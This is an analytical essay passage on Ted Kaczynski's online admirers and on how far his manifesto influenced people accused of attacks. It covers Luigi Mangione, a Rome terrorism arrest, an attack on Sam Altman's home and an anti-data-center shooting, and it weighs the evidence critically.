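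The main difficulty with trying to prevent attacks by watching critics is that very few critics plan one. Suppose 100 million American adults are afraid of what AI will do, and 20 of them, or one in five million, are planning an attack. Even if fear made an attack ten times more likely, it would be nearly useless for deciding whom to investigate. Threats, attempts to get weapons and praise for particular killings are much better signs, and the police can act on them without deciding whether a critique of technology is extreme.

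Lubrano and the Lowy Institute also recommend taking people's grievances seriously, on the theory that this leaves fewer of them desperate. The Lowy Institute gives the example of the Luddites, who first sought negotiation and legal protection and began breaking machines only after repeated failure. The comparison fits PauseAI, Stop AI and the neighbors of a planned data center fairly well, because a government could give them much of what they ask for. It fits ATR and Wilderness Front less well, because no negotiation could end with the dismantling of industry, and both groups believe that smaller concessions, such as cleaning up a polluted river, leave the system intact.

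## Online readers, and his influence on people accused of attacks

Most of Kaczynski's admirers belong to no organization and know him as "Uncle Ted", a figure in memes, video clips and Reddit threads. He is clearly popular online, but it is much harder to show that reading him has led anyone to violence.

### "Uncle Ted"

The best-known joke about Kaczynski uses the first sentence of his manifesto, "The Industrial Revolution and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race." People quote it when they complain about modern life, or replace "the Industrial Revolution" with something else, such as air fryers. Christ (2021), in *Why Right-Wing Extremists Love the Unabomber*, describes how the sentence spread from far-right forums to YouTube and TikTok.

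Some readers take him more seriously and call themselves "Ted-pilled", after the red pill that shows the hero of *The Matrix* the real world. Gray (2022) found that they regard Kaczynski as a prophet who foresaw the world Silicon Valley would build. They include right-wingers on the message board 4chan and "anti-woke" leftists on Reddit. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson has also praised Kaczynski's "smart analysis" of large organizations. Blake Masters, who helped Peter Thiel write *Zero to One*, recommended the manifesto while running for the US Senate in 2022.

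Kaczynski's manifesto is free online, and Sagar notes that the printed editions have thousands of four- and five-star reviews on Amazon. A website called The Ted K Archive collects his letters and essays, along with criticism of them.

Gray thinks young people respond to Kaczynski because they have grown up surrounded by screens, afraid of climate change and doubtful that ordinary politics can solve anything. Diggit Magazine's *From Manifesto to Myth* also links his revival to worries about the climate. Macnair, in *Eco-Fascism, Accelerationism, and Schizoposting*, reports that "Kaczynski posting" increased after his death in June 2023, especially among people too young to remember the bombings, and that some of it now concerns AI. These explanations are plausible, but they are based on reading posts rather than asking the people who wrote them.

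It is often impossible to tell which of Kaczynski's online fans are joking. One Reddit user whom Gray quotes wished that "Uncle Teddy" had published the manifesto without the terrorism, because then people could endorse it openly. This user seems to believe the argument and be embarrassed by the murders, but other fans seem to enjoy the murders as a way to shock people. People who are serious can also post something, see who agrees, and say afterwards that they were joking, so any single post is poor evidence of what its author believes.

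Kaczynski said he killed people so that readers would remember his argument (§96), but many of his newer fans may know only one sentence of it.

### How much of this material is there?

Researchers have collected many examples but measured little. Christ searched archives of 4chan's politics board for "Kaczynski" and got 17,214 results. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 134.5 million posts from the board, covering three and a half years. Even if all of Christ's results came from that period, they would amount to about one post in 7,800. The search would have missed posts that called him only "Uncle Ted" or "the Unabomber", and it would have counted posts that made fun of him.

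Macnair took images from iFunny, Reddit, TikTok and X to illustrate how posting about Kaczynski has merged with "schizoposting", a style of meme that imitates a stereotype of severe mental illness. One Reddit forum for the style had nearly 60,000 subscribers. Macnair worries that accelerationists, extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society through violence, could recruit there. But he thinks the vast majority of schizoposters have a strange hobby and are unlikely to hurt anyone. He chose the images as illustrations, so they can't show how common such posts are.

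Jordyn Abrams's November 2026 article for GNET has a similar limit. She separates extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from movements that borrow anti-technology ideas for other purposes. She then uses selected cases to argue that social media posts may lead people toward violence. Such cases can show that this is possible, but not how many people see the same posts and never become violent. The survey she cites linked support for political violence to fear of technology, not to reading Kaczynski.

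A more informative study would sample posts at random, have several people independently classify each one as a joke, approval or criticism, and follow the accounts over time. It would still miss private conversations, where people may be more candid.

### What eco-fascists take, and what they leave out

Eco-fascists, who combine the defense of nature with racial politics, have made Kaczynski one of their icons. *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism*, an article from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), describes how they share pictures of him as a saint on Telegram and wish him a happy birthday. When he turned 80, one user wrote that eight more years would be perfect, a reference to 88, the neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler". An informal neo-Nazi network on Telegram placed him in a "holy trinity" with Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma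 City in 1995, and Anders Breivik.

His attack on leftism appeals to far-right readers partly because it is easy to detach from the rest of the manifesto. According to Christ, Breivik copied passages and replaced words such as "leftism" with "multiculturalism". Eco-fascists also like his praise of wild nature, but they believe nature is hierarchical and expect the end of industry to restore the social order they want. Accelerationists share his hope for a collapse, but they want to build a white state afterward, while Kaczynski had no plan for a new society.

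Eco-fascists who claim Kaczynski as their own have to overlook much of what he wrote and said. In §192 of his manifesto, he writes that "in the struggle against the system, ethnic distinctions are of no importance". He calls conservatives "fools" (§50) because they complain about the loss of traditional values while supporting the economic growth that destroys them. He later dismissed Nazism as a "kook ideology" and, from prison, declared himself an "adversary" of the eco-fascists.

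Kaczynski objected to racism mostly for strategic reasons. He wanted to avoid ethnic conflict because it would distract people from fighting the system, and he favored mixing races and cultures for similar reasons. But his theory also rules out a racial state. Keeping races apart would require a large organization with border guards, records and police, the kind he wanted to abolish. He made much the same argument against the left's pursuit of social justice (§201).

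Some of his far-right readers have noticed the conflict. Christ describes a document on 4chan written in reply to people who thought Jews and minorities were the real problem. Its author agreed they were a problem but said industrial society was a far bigger one. Another poster argued that Kaczynski's revolution would eliminate the Jews anyway. So at least some of these readers know his priorities and have added their own racism to his ideas.

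His influence is harder to see in the far right's choice of targets. Christ found in 2021 that self-described eco-fascists, such as the man who murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch in 2019, had attacked the same kinds of people as other far-right terrorists. The Green Brigade, a small neo-Nazi group that attacked a Swedish mink farm in 2020, is a partial exception. In May 2026 two teenagers killed three people at a mosque in San Diego and left a manifesto that mixed neo-Nazism with other ideas. Abrams argues that commentators have paid too little attention to the pair's strong fear of technology (*In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters*). She may be right about what they believed, but they chose the same kind of target as other far-right terrorists.

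### Luigi Mangione

Luigi Mangione was charged with killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, in New York on December 4, 2024. In January 2024, he had given the manifesto four stars on the book review website Goodreads. In the passages that The Independent quotes, he calls many of the manifesto's predictions prescient. He says Kaczynski was violent, maimed innocent people and was "rightfully imprisoned", but thinks "extreme political revolutionary" is a more accurate label than "crazy luddite".

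The most quoted line in Mangione's review, that from Kaczynski's perspective "it's not terrorism, it's war and revolution", came from someone else's comment. The Intercept (2024) attributed the statement to Mangione's account, but Vice reports that he introduced it as an interesting "take" he had found online. He evidently thought it worth sharing, but that doesn't show that he believed it.

Mangione's diary is better evidence, because he wrote it while he was planning the killing. Prosecutors released extracts in June 2025, including an August 2024 entry that reads, "The target is insurance." Another note credits Kaczynski with some "good points", according to CBS News. Mangione's main criticism, quoted in Faheid's *Luigi Mangione’s diary reveals the motive for killing United Healthcare’s CEO*, is that Kaczynski's "indiscriminate atrocities" made him a monster in the public's eyes and so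 discredited his ideas, "no matter how true". He wanted an attack that would not endanger "innocents" and whose message ordinary people would understand.

Mangione had certainly read Kaczynski and thought about him while preparing to kill. In the extracts, he uses Kaczynski mainly as an example of how to lose an audience. They do not show that he got the idea of killing from the manifesto, and his goal was different from Kaczynski's. Prosecutors said he wanted to bring about a better healthcare system, which Kaczynski would have considered a reform that made industrial society easier to live in. Both men claimed to spare innocent people, though they decided for themselves who counted as innocent.

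Commentators have attributed more influence to Kaczynski than the diary does. Sagar says that Kaczynski "stands out" among the sources of Mangione's extremism, though he admits that the extent of any direct influence will probably never be known. Kirkus Reviews, discussing a book about Mangione by the journalist John H. Richardson, suggests that the killing might be the only known murder that can be "ascribed to a book club", since Mangione's club had picked the manifesto. However, nobody has accused the club's other members of killing anyone.

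The lawyers on each side had reasons to stress different motives. Sisak (2025), in *Accused UnitedHealthcare CEO killer Luigi Mangione said executive ‘had it coming’*, reports that state prosecutors called Mangione a "revolutionary anarchist". Mangione had used the same phrase to describe what Kaczynski was before becoming a terrorist. The prosecutors were then defending terrorism charges, which the judge dismissed in September 2025.

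In an 81-page filing on December 5, 2026, Luigi Mangione's defense lawyers blame the killing on pain from a back injury he suffered in a 2022 surfing accident. They say the word "pain" appears more than 500 times in his writings (Kost, *Luigi Mangione asks for 25 years*, 2026). They also say he considered suicide, then looked online for people in his position and found many stories of insurers obstructing treatment (ABC News, *Luigi Mangione's defense argues for sentence no more than 25 years*, 2026). The lawyers are seeking a shorter sentence, so their account is hardly neutral, but it explains why he chose an insurance executive, which Kaczynski's manifesto cannot. UnitedHealthcare says he was never a client. Pain may have made him angry, and Kaczynski may have given him some of his ideas about how to act on that anger.

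Mangione pleaded guilty on August 14, 2026, to two federal stalking charges and admitted in court to killing Thompson. Judge Margaret Garnett is due to sentence him on December 18. The advisory guidelines suggest roughly 24 to 30 years, but she could impose a life sentence, which prosecutors have indicated they want. His lawyers have asked for no more than 25 years. *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (Miller, 2026) reports that he also faces state murder charges, and that a hearing on December 10 will consider whether his federal plea bars them. In a letter to Garnett, Mangione apologized to Thompson's family and wrote that he was "certainly not a hero".

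### The arrest in Rome

On April 3, 2026, police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. Lubrano reports that the man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, where he allegedly promoted violence and encouraged attacks on major institutions. In June he was still a suspect.

If the accusations are true, Kaczynski's influence was more direct here than in Mangione's case, because the suspect shared Kaczynski's hatred of technological society and was also interested in his methods. But this account comes from the authorities and Lubrano's summary, whereas Mangione's diary is in his own words.

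Lubrano describes the suspect as an anarcho-primitivist, so the suspect may have combined Kaczynski's example with ideas that Kaczynski thought foolish. Hundreds of thousands of people followed the account, but the case concerns only the man who ran it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A week later, on April 10, a man attacked the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was not hurt. Within hours, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Lubrano says Moreno-Gama reportedly carried a manifesto about AI's dangers to human existence. In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". Months earlier, he had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" the heads of technology companies in a podcast interview. As of June, he was accused of the attack but had not been convicted.

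The document seems closer to writing about AI risk, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's book, than to Kaczynski's work. Lubrano's account of it does not mention Kaczynski, and its reported subject is not what he feared most, which was that people would lose their freedom. He would have opposed even a perfectly safe AI. The resemblance to writing about AI risk is not a good reason to blame a particular author, because the same warning has appeared in newspapers for years. Altman himself signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nor does the warning imply that individuals should attack anyone, and Yudkowsky has said publicly that they should not.

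The clearest influence on the man accused of attacking Altman's home is Mangione, whose first name he had used as a verb. One could trace a line of influence from Kaczynski through Mangione to the attack, but hardly any of Kaczynski's argument survives. Mangione wanted to change health insurance, and the accused man apparently wanted to stop AI. The three share the belief that violence gets attention for a cause, which anarchists called "propaganda of the deed" about a century before Kaczynski sent his first bomb.

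### Three kinds of grievance

Lubrano divides the fears behind anti-technology extremism into fears for material, ontological and existential security. Material security covers things like people's jobs, money and surroundings. Ontological security, a term from sociology, is a stable sense of who one is and what one's life means. Existential security here means the survival of humanity.

Kaczynski's manifesto is mostly about loss of meaning, and his 2016 book adds a concern about threats to existence. The Rome suspect's views are probably closer to the manifesto, since anarcho-primitivists believe that civilization oppresses people and cuts them off from a natural way of life. The man accused of attacking Altman's home was concerned with threats to existence, if the reports about his document are accurate.

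Mangione's grievance was mainly material, because it concerned pain and medical care. But he was angry at insurance companies rather than technology, so he fits the scheme only loosely. His review suggests he also sympathized somewhat with Kaczynski's complaint about modern life, but that wasn't why he chose his target.

A shooting in Indianapolis is a better example of a material grievance. On April 6, 2026, someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Nobody was hurt. Abrams (2026) points out in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents opposed the project and only one turned to violence. The gunman gave no reasons in the note, but neighbors usually object to data centers because of noise and the use of water and power. Nothing in the note suggests that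 the gunman had read Kaczynski.

The three grievances call for different responses. A city can move a data center or make its owner pay for the water. Governments can negotiate limits on dangerous AI and publish evidence on whether they work. It is much less clear what any government could do for someone who finds modern life meaningless, the grievance Kaczynski wrote about most.

AI companies could at least avoid making people feel helpless. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. Executives who talk this way repeat one of Kaczynski's premises, that nobody can steer technology by ordinary means. They draw an optimistic conclusion from it, but someone who expects to lose a job or a child to AI may not.

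### Did reading him make a difference?

Investigators examine what attackers have read, but they seldom check what similar people who attacked nobody have read. Suppose 3 out of 30 attackers had read the manifesto. If one in ten equally angry people of the same age who attacked nobody had also read it, the attackers' reading would be no evidence that it influenced them. If only one in a hundred had, attackers would be ten times as likely to have read it, but people already drawn to violence might have sought out a violent author.

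Showing that the manifesto made a difference would require signs that someone changed their plans after reading it. Mangione's diary comes closest to providing them. He considered a bombing, rejected it, and used Kaczynski to explain why bombers lose public support. Kaczynski's example may therefore have helped turn a man who was planning a murder away from an attack that could have killed many more people, and this is its best-documented effect in these three cases.

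Readers also far outnumber attackers. Thousands of people have praised the printed editions on Amazon alone, and presumably almost none of them have attacked anyone. Many more must have read the free copies online.

A text can still be dangerous if very few of its readers act on it. The evidence of Kaczynski's influence is stronger for ITS, the Mexican group that began by following his ideas and, like him, attacked scientists. But ITS kept claiming attacks after giving up his hope of revolution, so even in this case his argument cannot explain all of the violence.
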